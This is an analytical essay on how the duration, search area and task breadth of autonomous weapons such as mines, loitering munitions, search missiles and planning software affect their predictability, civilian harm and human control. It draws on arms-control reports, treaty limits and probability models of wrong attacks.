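# How duration, area and range of tasks affect the predictability and control of autonomous weapons

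## Three kinds of autonomous weapon and three things that vary

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. Selecting means choosing one object or person from those the sensors detect, and engaging means attacking it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The United States and more than two dozen other countries operate close-in weapon systems, rapid-firing guns that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles and aircraft. Usually a person picks the target and fires. When too many threats arrive at once, the operator can turn on an automatic mode, in which a computer picks the targets and fires. The operator can stop it with an override switch. A landmine also meets the definition, because the soldier who lays it does not choose who or what will set it off.

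Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Critics fear that these weapons will strike the wrong people and that users will be unable to foresee or stop what they do. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) argues that how strong these concerns are depends on what kind of system is autonomous. It distinguishes munitions (the round itself), platforms (the vehicle or battery that fires rounds) and "operational systems" (software that plans a battle and directs other units). "Battle-management level" is a clearer name for the last group, since "operational" has other uses in this field. Horowitz thought munitions raise few new problems, platforms raise more, and battle management raises the most.

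That ordering is plausible, but he reached it by reasoning about weapons that mostly did not exist yet. Testing it against weapons that people have used or are now building requires terms with fixed meanings.

### Discrimination, controllability and predictability

Discrimination is the ability to tell lawful targets from civilians, civilian objects and friendly forces. A missile that homes in on a warship and passes over the ferry beside it discriminates well. Lawyers call the corresponding duty distinction, though the legal duty protects civilians and not one's own troops. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, explains that the law permits attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military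 objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship qualifies by its nature. A bridge or a house qualifies only while it is in military use, and it may lose that status within an hour.

An autonomous weapon cannot directly detect whether something is a lawful target. It relies on a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target, such as a radar frequency, a shape, or a weight on a pressure plate. A false target is anything that matches the profile but is not a lawful target. Much of the difficulty with discrimination depends on how many false targets a weapon will encounter.

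Controllability is the degree to which people can limit a weapon's effects beforehand and stop or correct it in time once it is operating. The crew of a ship's automatic gun can stop its fire with a switch, whereas the people who laid an ordinary minefield can fence it off but cannot supervise it. A weapon that nobody can recall may still be controllable enough if its effects are narrow and known in advance, and a weapon with wide effects may be tolerable if someone can stop it in time.

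A weapon's predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do and what will follow from its use in a given place and time. A soldier who lays a mine can predict that pressure on the plate will set it off, but cannot predict who will step on it. The first is a matter of technical predictability and the second of operational predictability.

A weapon can follow its rules predictably even when its user cannot predict what it will strike. Suppose a weapon's only rule is to strike any tracked vehicle with a hot engine inside a marked square of ground. When its user activates it, the only such vehicles there are tanks. Two hours later the tanks have left, and a civilian crew starts a bulldozer to clear rubble. The weapon strikes the bulldozer. It has not malfunctioned, and an engineer who knew the rule and saw the bulldozer could have predicted the strike, but the user could not because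 they had not seen the bulldozer. Boulanin and colleagues point out that even weapons that follow fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y" are hard to predict in use, because the consequences of each output depend on the surroundings at the time of attack, which may have changed since activation.

Technical predictability also has limits. In *Known Unknowns*, a study of data problems in military systems, Holland Michel (2021) warned that autonomous systems may not perform in use as they did in testing, and that they will inevitably fail in ways that cannot be individually anticipated. The problem is worse for a weapon that keeps learning after activation, because users cannot rely on it to keep behaving as it did when it was tested. More testing helps with these problems, but it helps much less with hazards such as an unseen bulldozer, which users can anticipate only if they know enough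 about where and when the weapon will operate.

It makes little sense to give a weapon a single predictability score. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines what predictability should mean for military AI. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of the institute's work, draws on that study to conclude that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable. It varies with the user's capacity to understand the system and with the environment. A trained crew may be able to predict what a weapon will do in an empty desert but not beside a town.

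### Horowitz's argument, level by level

Horowitz begins at the munition level with the AMRAAM, an American "fire and forget" air-to-air missile. A pilot uses long-range radar data to launch it at an aircraft that is usually beyond sight, and the missile then finds the aircraft with its own radar. Few people object to it, and Horowitz does not count it as autonomous, because the pilot has picked the target. He argues that a person would still launch a more autonomous missile and judge whether it is necessary to fire on that target or group of targets. The added autonomy would operate between launch and impact, where it may help the missile hit the right object or evade countermeasures. He concludes that most imaginable autonomous munitions will be no harder to control than today's weapons. He also argues that armed forces are unlikely to adopt an autonomous munition unless it is demonstrably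 better than a semi-autonomous one.

The claim about the person who launches the weapon holds for the AMRAAM pilot, who has a particular aircraft on the radar screen. It holds less well for someone who launches a munition to search for whatever matches its profile. That person has chosen a class of targets and an area, but does not know which object the munition will strike, or where or when. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that seeks out radars, would destroy a radar on the roof of a school as readily as one on a military base. Horowitz grants that this may be a fault, but he denies that it makes the Harpy inherently unpredictable, because the weapon does not use a complicated algorithm. In the terms used above, he has shown that such a munition is technically predictable. He has not addressed its operational predictability, which includes whether it will strike a radar on a school.

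A platform-level autonomous weapon carries munitions and chooses when to fire them. Almost no such systems were in service in 2016, though close-in guns were arguably an exception, so Horowitz reasons from imagined cases. One is a drone that looks like today's armed Reaper but can fly around the world after activation, look for a particular person or group, and launch missiles at them. He thinks a platform that stays inside a confined space in a clear war zone need not be a problem, depending on its programming, but that drones patrolling in search of insurgents carry a much greater risk. He explains, somewhat loosely, that fragility grows as the machine has to do more "work" in discrimination. A close-in gun must pick out fast objects heading for the ship, and little else in the sky looks like that, whereas a drone that hunts insurgents must tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle and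 recognise when a fighter is surrendering.

Horowitz's third level is software that estimates the chance of victory, chooses whether to attack, draws up a plan and directs people or machines to carry it out. In 2016 he found no sign that anyone was developing such a system. The problem he foresees here is different in kind from the school roof. A planning program may weigh risks in ways that no staff officer would, and so choose actions that follow logically from its programming but that the people carrying them out did not foresee. Anyone who knows the Harpy's rule and its surroundings can work out the result, but knowing how a planner was programmed does not tell its users what it will choose, because it is meant to find plans that nobody has worked out beforehand. Its technical predictability is therefore in doubt even before the surroundings change.

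Horowitz also considers counterarguments. Armed forces have little reason to field unpredictable weapons, since these would also be worse at their missions, and he doubts that commanders will trust algorithms to do fundamental planning rather than just advise on it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might commit fewer crimes than soldiers because they feel no rage and do not tire. Horowitz treats these as empirical questions on which there was little convincing evidence, and says that his ranking of the levels is speculation. But the incentive to avoid unpredictable weapons only discourages armed forces from fielding those they know to be unpredictable. They may well field a weapon that performed reliably in trials and discover its operational unpredictability in use.

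Horowitz makes an exception to his own rule. He imagines cruise missiles that loiter for days instead of hours, travel around the world, and attack particular individuals or ships when these meet certain criteria. He says such missiles could raise other questions, and uses them as an example of how geography and time affect whether an autonomous weapon is appropriate. These missiles are munitions, so if the level alone determined how hard a weapon is to control, they would be no harder to control than other munitions. Conversely, the platform in its confined war zone may cause little concern even though it is a platform. The level must therefore be a proxy for something else that usually, but not always, rises with it.

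The imagined missile in his example flies for longer than a Harpy, covers more ground and has a harder recognition task, so the example does not show whether the worry comes from one of these differences or from all of them together.

### Duration, geographic scope and task breadth

Autonomous weapons vary in duration, geographic scope and task breadth, which should be measured separately. Duration is how long a weapon may attack without a new human decision. Geographic scope is the area within which it may search for and attack targets. Task breadth is the number and variety of judgements left to the machine, from recognising one signal to planning an operation.

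Duration here means how long a weapon can operate without a new human decision to fire. It is easy to confuse with endurance, which is how long the weapon can keep running. A drone that can fly for ten hours but needs a person's approval before every shot has almost no duration in this sense. An air-defence battery in automatic mode can fire without a new decision, so its duration is as long as its crew allows, even if someone sits beside the override switch.

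A weapon can meet more false targets if it searches a larger area or searches for longer. A larger area has more of them to begin with, while a longer search allows more time for things to arrive or change. Suppose a region has one civilian bulldozer for every ten square kilometres. A weapon that searches ten square kilometres will meet one on average, and a weapon that searches a hundred will meet ten. Searching the same ground for longer adds none if the bulldozers stay where they are, but if two more drive in every hour, five hours add another ten. Over an empty stretch of sea, both area and duration may increase a good deal without much harm, so every comparison has to take the surroundings into account.

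Duration also affects how far ahead the person who activates the weapon must judge. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and some hold that it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues place the beginning at activation, because from then on any person or object in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger. On that view, the user's assumptions about who and what is there must remain true until the weapon stops. They note that hours, days, weeks or even months can pass between activation and the use of force. They expect consequences to be generally less predictable as the distance in time and space grows, though this also depends on the type of weapon and environment.

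A broader task requires the machine to make more kinds of judgement. A weapon that responds to one signal can be wrong in few ways, and its user can list most of them. Each further judgement, such as whether a man is armed or which of two bridges matters more, adds new kinds of error and makes the possible errors harder to list.

Duration, area and range of tasks should be assessed separately, as a mine and a planning program show. The mine may remain dangerous for years, but it stays in one place and responds to a single stimulus. The program may run for only a few minutes, but in that time it may rank targets, assign units to them and weigh expected losses. A single index of "autonomy" might give both a middling score, which would not show how to control either. A timer that disarms the mine after a month removes most of its danger, but the same timer would have no effect on the program,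 which would have finished long before. The distinction also matters for law, because limits on time and area do not address problems caused by the range of tasks.

### One definition for very different weapons

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that the usual definition, which the US Department of Defense, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share in substance, is too broad for most purposes. It includes landmines, missiles that home on radars and systems that shoot down other missiles. Read literally, it even includes a combat dog, or a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and "engages" them with propaganda. They also object to the definition of lethal autonomous weapons that the Geneva experts reached in 2026, which covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. This includes weapons designed to hit only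 objects, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill.

One remedy would be to require more of a weapon before calling it autonomous. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that it must, among other things, be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood answer that nobody could adequately test such a machine, so the definition would make every autonomous weapon unlawful before any debate began. This objection may read too much into "internal states", since even a simple counter changes its state. Their stronger objection is that every added requirement excludes some weapons that plausibly belong in the class.

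Lundgren and Wood recommend a broad base definition, close to the usual one but restricted to machines and worded so that a broken weapon still counts. Users then add whichever further terms their purpose requires, and the paper lists ten. The first four are the level of autonomy, the functions in which the weapon operates autonomously, whether its designers meant it to kill, and whether it attacks people or objects. Finding, tracking and engaging a target count as separate functions. The other six terms concern mobility, swarming, explosive or kinetic force, electronic warfare, cyber operations and information operations. The term for functions is close to task breadth, but the list does not include duration or area. Lundgren and Wood do not claim that it is complete, and the loitering missile that troubled Horowitz suggests that both should be added.

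The broad base definition is useful here because it allows comparison of weapons that a narrower definition would separate, but some cases are hard to classify. Software that proposes targets or plans which a person must approve is a decision-support system and falls outside the definition, provided that the approval is a real decision. The comparison includes Lavender and Maven, Israeli and American military programs that help to find targets, because they are borderline cases. The other cases include the Patriot, an American air-defence missile battery, and loitering munitions, which are one-way armed drones that circle over an area until they find a target or run out of fuel.

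The entries below are rough orders of magnitude, and those for patrol craft and planning software describe possible uses more than established practice. Scope and breadth tend to increase down the table, but no column increases at every row, and duration varies irregularly. This unevenness makes it easier to separate their effects, which would be impossible if all three always increased together.

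| Case | Level | Duration | Geographic scope | Task breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Munition | Months to years | The spot where it lies | One stimulus, such as pressure |
| Missile that searches for its target | Munition | Minutes | A patch near the end of its flight | One class of object |
| Loitering munition | Munition | Hours | The area over which it circles | One signal or class of object |
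| Patriot battery in automatic mode | Platform | As long as the crew leaves the mode on | The airspace within its reach | Several classes, including friendly aircraft |
| AI-guided drone in Ukraine | Munition | Seconds to minutes | The last stretch of its flight | Following or recognising vehicles and people |
| Armed aircraft or boat on patrol | Platform | Hours to weeks | A region or sea area | Many kinds of object in changing surroundings |
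| Target lists (Lavender, Maven) | Decision support, close to battle management | None, if a person really decides on each target | A whole theatre of war | Sorting many kinds of data into proposed targets |
| Software agents that plan and direct operations | Battle management | Minutes to a whole campaign | A whole theatre of war | Choosing targets, assigning units, weighing risks |

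## Mines: long duration, no movement, one simple task

A mine stays in place and responds to one stimulus, so its area and range of tasks are small, but it can remain active for a long time. Mines are therefore the best available test of how duration alone affects predictability and control.

In a common type of anti-personnel landmine, a weight of more than about 10 kilograms on a pressure plate compresses a spring far enough to set off the explosive. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kilograms. These figures come from Richard Moyes's *Target Profiles* (2019), a paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Moyes points out that a weapon with only a pressure sensor can represent its targets only as pressure. Anti-personnel mines are intended for enemy soldiers, but a farmer or a cow also weighs more than 10 kilograms. The higher threshold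 of an anti-vehicle mine excludes people on foot but not a loaded tractor.

Sea mines have more varied triggers. A contact mine usually explodes when a vessel touches it. An influence mine detects a passing ship's magnetic, acoustic, seismic or pressure "signature" without contact (The Indian Express, *Iran’s untraced mines in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Iran's moored Maham 3 and seabed Maham 7 both combine acoustic and magnetic sensors (Zee News, *Iran’s 1987-style mine tactic*, 2026). Such a mine may not react to a small wooden boat, but it could mistake a tanker for a warship, since both are large, noisy and full of steel.

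### CAPTOR

The American Mark 60 CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), in service from 1979 to 2001, was a far more selective influence mine. An aircraft, ship or submarine released a capsule containing a Mark 46 torpedo, and an anchor held the capsule in deep water for weeks or months. According to Military Periscope, a weapons reference service, the capsule also contained a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures.

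*Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system*, a patent for a mine of this kind, describes how the mine detects and attacks a target. Equipment on the casing first detects sound passively. When it picks up a possible target, it switches on an active transducer, which emits sound to classify the object. If the object qualifies as a target, the casing opens and the torpedo swims out and homes in on it. CAPTOR's designers meant it to ignore surface craft and friendly submarines, according to *mk 60 captor mine*, a page from the VP-4 Association, which is connected with a US Navy patrol squadron. These descriptions of the design don't include how often CAPTOR mistook one vessel for another.

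*Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for the Geneva talks, counts encapsulated torpedoes among existing autonomous weapons. It notes that communicating with underwater weapons to deactivate them is particularly difficult.

CAPTOR isolates the effect of duration less well than a landmine does. Although the capsule did not move, its torpedo could reach a target about 7.3 kilometres away, so it covered roughly 167 square kilometres. The narrow target profile made so large an area tolerable, since few civilian objects sound like a submarine. The more likely mistake was an attack on a friendly or neutral submarine missing from the library. That risk grew with time, because a neutral navy might buy boats of the same class as the enemy's after the mine was laid. Janes, in *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*, reports that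 the US Navy plans a successor that carries the newer Mark 54 torpedo.

### What the user knows, and for how long

Wear aside, a mine works the same way on its three-hundredth day as on its first, so its technical predictability stays constant. Its operational predictability declines, because the user forecasts who will pass from what they know when they lay the mine. That forecast becomes less reliable as the front moves, armies withdraw, or families return to their fields.

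Moyes applies this argument to weapons that fire on sensor data in general. A commander is likely to have less detailed information when the area is wider and the operation longer. As that information ages, an assumption behind the attack is more likely to have become false. He cites a March 2019 ICRC statement that a combatant's legal assessments must be reasonably close in time to the strike.

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each day there is a 2 per cent chance of an event that changes who uses a road. The chance that the original picture of who uses it still holds after n days is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 55 per cent after 30 days, 9 per cent after 120 days and less than 0.1 per cent after a year. Real changes do not arrive at a steady rate, and the daily chance might be far lower on a quiet border and far higher on a retreating front.

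Leaving an ordinary mine in place for longer changes who it is likely to hit, but it explodes only once, so it can still hit only the people within reach of that blast. If nine in ten vehicles on a road are military in the week an anti-vehicle mine is laid, and any of them can trigger it, it will probably destroy a military one. But if the mine is still there after the army has gone, its victim will almost certainly be a civilian.

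The user's knowledge of the area goes out of date more slowly if they watch it. But a buried mine has no override switch, so watching by drone, for example, does not protect people walking into the minefield unless someone, such as a sentry, can turn them back.

A user can lose track even of the mines themselves, as Iran reportedly did in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Iran mined the strait after the American and Israeli attack of 28 February. When a ceasefire came, its foreign minister said that ships could pass "with due consideration of technical limitations", which US officials took to mean the mines. *Iran 'Loses Track' Of Mines Planted Under Hormuz, Reopening Delayed* (ABP Live, 2026) reports that these officials told the *New York Times* that Iran had scattered the mines from small boats, might not have recorded every position, and had laid some in ways that let them drift.

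Those officials spoke for one side in the war, and *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) reports Tehran's claim that only it knows where the mines are. Iran also shut the strait again within hours over Israeli strikes in Lebanon, so the mines were not the only obstacle. Still, clearing them was slow. In March US officials had put the number identified at around a dozen. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that American forces began preparing to clear the strait on 11 April, and that their commander did not announce until late August that the recognised shipping lanes were free of mines.

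### How treaties put numbers on duration

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them.

The longer a mine drifts, the larger the area in which it could strike a ship. In a current of two kilometres an hour, it will be two kilometres away after an hour. After a month in the same current, it could be more than 1,400 kilometres away, among ships whose captains have no reason to expect it. The one-hour limit therefore restricts the area a mine can threaten as well as the duration of the threat.

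The convention sets no fixed time limit for anchored mines. They must become harmless as soon as they break loose, but while they stay moored, the parties promise only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. If the mines cease to be under surveillance, the parties must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. When the war ends, each party must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

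These rules bind only if every belligerent in a war has joined the convention. According to a later article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, this condition has kept the convention from strictly applying in any war since 1907. The article adds that the convention covers only automatic contact mines, not influence mines such as the Maham types and CAPTOR. It concludes that the convention still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

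Governments set more exact limits for land mines in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996). It entered into force in December 1998, and the United Nations treaty record lists 106 parties. Its strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or missiles scatter from a distance. Manufacturers must design these so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it by permanently exhausting an essential part, such as a battery. Together, the two mechanisms must ensure that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

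For every 10,000 activated mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain live after 30 days and up to 10 after 120 days. If the first mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup must disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000, or 99 per cent.

The effect is easier to see in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine in the ground for one day. Ten thousand mines without any such mechanism would produce 36.5 million mine-days over ten years if nobody cleared or triggered them. Under the Protocol's limits the most they could produce is about 425,000:

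| Period | Live mines, at most | Mine-days, at most |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Next 90 days | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Rest of the ten years | 10 | about 35,000 |

That is a little over 1 per cent of the original total, and most of it falls in the first month, when the user's knowledge is most up to date. The result depends heavily on the backup. If the backup failed in all 1,000 mines that had not destroyed themselves, the total would rise to about 3.9 million.

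The Protocol also exempts anti-personnel mines laid by hand from the time limits if they lie in a marked area that soldiers monitor and a fence or other barrier keeps civilians out. The force must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties. A user may therefore either limit how long the mine lasts or control who comes near it. This safeguard can fail in war, since the Protocol excuses a party that loses the area to enemy action. Moyes notes that fences decay and guards flee while the mines keep working, and that marking can shift the burden of staying safe onto civilians.

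The Protocol sets no percentages for scattered anti-vehicle mines. They must have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup, but only "to the extent feasible". The Protocol does not cover anti-ship mines. States could also delay meeting the self-destruction percentages for up to nine years for mines they had already produced.

### Self-destruction in the field

The Protocol sets a design standard, but there is little public evidence of how such mechanisms perform in war. The largest known use of the American Gator system, which scatters anti-tank and anti-personnel mines from a bomb that opens in the air, was in the 1991 Gulf War. *Запрещенное оружие* (Rambler, 2026), a Russian summary of *New York Times* reporting, gives totals of more than 1,300 bombs and about 116,000 mines for that war. It reports that the mines do not always self-destruct as designed, but gives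 no failure rate. If all the mines had only just met the Protocol's later limits, 11,600 could have remained after 30 days and 116 after 120. The bombs also often drifted well off course when aircraft released them from a great height or in strong wind, so users could be wrong from the first day about where the mines lay.

In March 2026, images from a village near Shiraz, in southern Iran, appeared to show Gator anti-tank mines in streets and back gardens. CBS News could not independently verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment (*U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, 2026). Iranian state television reported several deaths. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported in *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026) that one man died after he picked up a mine that had landed near his car. Nobody has established when the mines fell, so it is not known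 whether their timers failed.

It does show that timers can be dangerous even when they work. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that a mine of this type may explode hours or days after it lands, beside someone who does not know it is there. If 10,000 scattered mines met the 30-day limit and nobody triggered or cleared them, at least 9,000 would explode by themselves in that time. A mine that only runs out of battery avoids that danger, but it leaves its explosive in the ground.

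### Whether mines are a fair comparison

Some governments distinguish "automatic" weapons, whose behaviour they regard as more predictable, from "autonomous" ones. Germany has proposed reserving "autonomous" for systems that assess a changing situation without pre-defined goals and reason about how to act. A pressure plate does neither, and it does not search for targets or interpret images. Experience with mines therefore cannot show how often a camera-guided weapon will mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, or how its software will behave in weather it was not tested in.

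Moyes replies that both labels cover the same process, in which a machine analyses sensor readings and force is then applied at a time and place that no person specified. The ICRC reports that many experts see no clear technical distinction between highly automated and autonomous weapons. It prefers a broad definition because studying existing weapons can show what makes some of them acceptable. The CAPTOR mine weakens the case for excluding mines because they are simple, since it classified what it detected before releasing a weapon that searched for the target.

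The objection is right about recognition, but it does not affect what we can learn from mines about duration. Horowitz expected munitions to be the easiest kind of autonomous weapon to control, partly because their algorithms are simple. A landmine has almost no algorithm, yet governments have needed fences, timers and clearance duties to contain it.

The harm depends on the mine's trigger as well as on duration. A mine that only enemy soldiers could set off would threaten few civilians however long it lasted, and even a crude trigger does little damage if it is active only briefly in front of watchful troops. The Protocol allows for this by letting soldiers leave mines that throw fragments in a narrow arc unfenced for up to 72 hours, provided that the mines are right beside the unit that placed them and that soldiers keep civilians away. The longer a weapon is active, the more harm the faults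 in its target profile can cause, so the cruder the profile, the shorter the time a user can responsibly leave the weapon active.

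## Missiles and drones that search an area for one kind of target

Unlike a mine, which stays in one place for months or years, a missile or drone that searches for its target flies for minutes or hours and may cover hundreds of square kilometres in that time. Its task is still narrow, since it has to recognise only one kind of object, such as a warship, a tank or a working radar. These weapons therefore show how a larger search area affects discrimination when the range of tasks stays small.

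### Homing and searching

A pilot who fires an AMRAAM at a distant aircraft has chosen that aircraft, even if the pilot never sees it. According to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a pilot attacking beyond visual range decides whether to fire by considering the radar contact's altitude and airspeed, any friend-or-foe signal and the wider situation. Some missiles receive data on the particular target before launch. Others fly to a point in space, switch on their seeker there and look for anything that fits their parameters. A missile that locks on this late could home in on the wrong aircraft, so the pilot has to fire it so that only the intended targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

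Since the Second World War, users of homing weapons have had to find a target before firing. Germany's Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then used two hydrophones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at ships they had already found, because a shot into the open ocean would have wasted the torpedo. Scharre and Horowitz generalise that a homing weapon is useless unless its user knows where a particular target is, because it has a narrow view and a short flight. They apply the same reasoning to the sensor fuzed weapon, which releases several homing submunitions over a group of tanks. Its user has to know where the group is but does not pick each tank. The weapon cannot search several kilometres of ground to find the tanks.

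The user of a loitering munition does not have to choose a particular target before launch. The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, both attack radars. The HARM has a range of about 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for roughly four and a half minutes, and its user has to fire it at a particular radar. The Harpy has a range of about 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. Its user can send it to an area without knowing of a radar there, and it will dive on any that meets its criteria. According to Scharre and Horowitz, a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. The chief technical differences are flight time and the area covered.

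In Horowitz's scheme, the HARM and the Harpy are both munitions, and their tasks are almost equally narrow. Because they differ in duration and area, the user knows which radar the HARM will strike, but only what class of radar the Harpy will strike. Horowitz had helped to draw this distinction a year before he published his three levels, and it explains the difference between these two weapons better than the levels do.

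### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for ships. The land-attack Tomahawk navigated by comparing the ground beneath it with a stored map, which does not work over water, so the anti-ship version used radar. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on American missiles, a crew launched the missile in the general direction of the target. At some distance from the target's expected position, it began flying a serpentine search pattern. A passive receiver scanned for enemy radar emissions, and the missile's own radar then locked on to a ship it had detected.

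The missile had to search because ships move. A ship at 30 knots (nautical miles an hour) covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour. If nobody knows its heading, it could then be anywhere in a circle with an area of π × 15², or about 707 square nautical miles. Doubling the delay to an hour doubles the radius to 30 nautical miles and quadruples the area to about 2,827 square nautical miles.

Long flights make such delays likely. *tomahawk asm*, a discussion on a wargaming forum, gives the missile's maximum range as 250 nautical miles and includes a recollection that it could not receive updates in flight. At about 500 knots, the missile would have taken half an hour to fly that far. Any time between the sighting and the launch would have added to the delay, and the circle would have kept growing while the missile searched.

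A larger area may contain more ships that are not the target. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, gives a formula for this problem. Jacques, of the US Air Force Institute of Technology, considered a weapon that can attack only once. It looks for a single target that is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A, among false targets scattered at random. If the weapon would attack false targets at an average rate of a per unit of area searched, the chance that it encounters the real target before it attacks something else is

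(1 − e^(−aA)) / (aA).

Suppose there is one other large ship for every 100 square nautical miles, and the seeker attacks the first large ship it meets. Then a is 0.01 per square nautical mile. These inputs are invented, but they show how quickly the odds worsen with the age of the ship's last known position:

| Age of last known position | Area the ship could be in (square nautical miles) | Chance of encountering it before a wrong attack |
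|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 177 | 47% |
| 30 minutes | 707 | 14% |
| 60 minutes | 2,827 | 3.5% |

With a better seeker that mistook only one merchant ship in ten for its target, the chance would be 72 per cent after half an hour and 33 per cent after an hour. The circle is the worst case. A commander who knows the ship's heading can leave out most of the circle, and a ship travelling at 15 knots could be in only a quarter of the area.

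The Navy took the missile out of service in the 1990s. Seaforces Online's *rgm-109 tomahawk ugm tlam*, an enthusiasts' page, dates the withdrawal to 1994 and says the missile was then converted to a land-attack version. The reason for the withdrawal is not established. A contributor to the wargaming forum remembered the missiles as more trouble than they were worth because distant, moving ships were hard to target. On an aviation forum, in a thread called *Upgrade to Tomahawk to hit moving targets at sea*, contributors recalled that money was short and that most of the missile's likely targets had gone by the 1990s. Both explanations are plausible, but they are anonymous recollections, and neither is evidence that danger to merchant ships played a part.

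Later missiles can receive new information in flight. Scharre and Horowitz note that the Block IV Tomahawk has a communications link through which its users can give it a new target. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* reports that updates sent through fleet headquarters were enough to hit moving targets in some circumstances. The Navy has since returned to the idea of an anti-ship version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has described its development.

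In the example above, an update five minutes before arrival would reduce the search area from 707 square nautical miles to 20. The missile may still have to search that smaller area. The LRASM, a newer American anti-ship missile, uses satellite and inertial navigation to reach a "general target area" and can change its own course on the way, according to The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile*. If a missile depends on updates and an enemy jams its link, the search area grows again from the time of the last update.

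### The chance of a wrong attack

On land, the US Air Force had a similar problem with vehicles that come out of hiding only briefly. Marzolf writes in *Time Critical Targeting* that in the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo campaign, the Air Force often could not find and strike such a vehicle before it disappeared again. One proposed remedy was the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small jet-powered munition. It would fly a search pattern for up to 30 minutes, use a laser radar to classify the vehicles it found, and dive on the first one it recognised as a target.

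*Critical Targets*, a program slide on the Federation of American Scientists website, claims that a dispenser of four LOCAAS munitions could search up to 100 square nautical miles, or about 343 square kilometres. If roads and terrain did not confine it, a missile launcher driving away at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area that size after about 21 minutes. The United States never deployed LOCAAS, but Air Force researchers analysed in detail how such a weapon could go wrong.

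Jacques treats the rate of wrong attacks as the number of false targets per square kilometre multiplied by the probability that the seeker mistakes one for a real target. The rate therefore depends on the place as well as the weapon. Jacques expects it to be much lower for a munition searching for Scud missile launchers in a desert than for one searching for a command van near a highway intersection.

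In most searches there may be several real targets, and an attack on any of them counts as a success. Let a be the rate at which the munition would attack false targets per square kilometre searched, and b the rate at which it would attack real ones. If both kinds are scattered at random, the chance that it has attacked nothing after x square kilometres is e^(−(a+b)x). The chance that it then makes a wrong attack in the next small patch, dx, is a·dx. Multiplying the two and adding up all the patches from zero to A gives the chance of a wrong attack by a single-shot weapon:

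a/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)A)).

Jacques derives the same expression for a correct attack, with b in the numerator instead of a. The part in brackets is the chance that the munition attacks anything, and the fraction with a in the numerator is the share of attacks that are wrong.

Suppose there is one civilian bulldozer for every ten square kilometres, and the seeker misclassifies one in a hundred as a tank. Then a is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. If there is also one tank for every hundred square kilometres, and the seeker recognises 80 per cent of them, b is 0.008. These figures are illustrative and do not describe LOCAAS or any other weapon.

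In this case, a munition that searches 50 square kilometres has a 4.0 per cent chance of a wrong attack, a 32 per cent chance of a correct one, and a 64 per cent chance of finding nothing to attack. If it searches 1,000 square kilometres, it will almost certainly attack something, and the chance of a wrong attack rises to 11.1 per cent. Searching a larger area cannot raise that chance further, because the munition destroys itself in its only attack.

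The result also depends on the enemy being there:

| Rate of correct attacks, b (per square km) | Chance of a wrong attack over 50 square km | Chance of a wrong attack over 1,000 square km | Share of all attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 4.0% | 11.1% | 11% |
| 0.0008 (tanks ten times rarer) | 4.8% | 46.4% | 56% |
| 0 (no tanks) | 4.9% | 63.2% | 100% |

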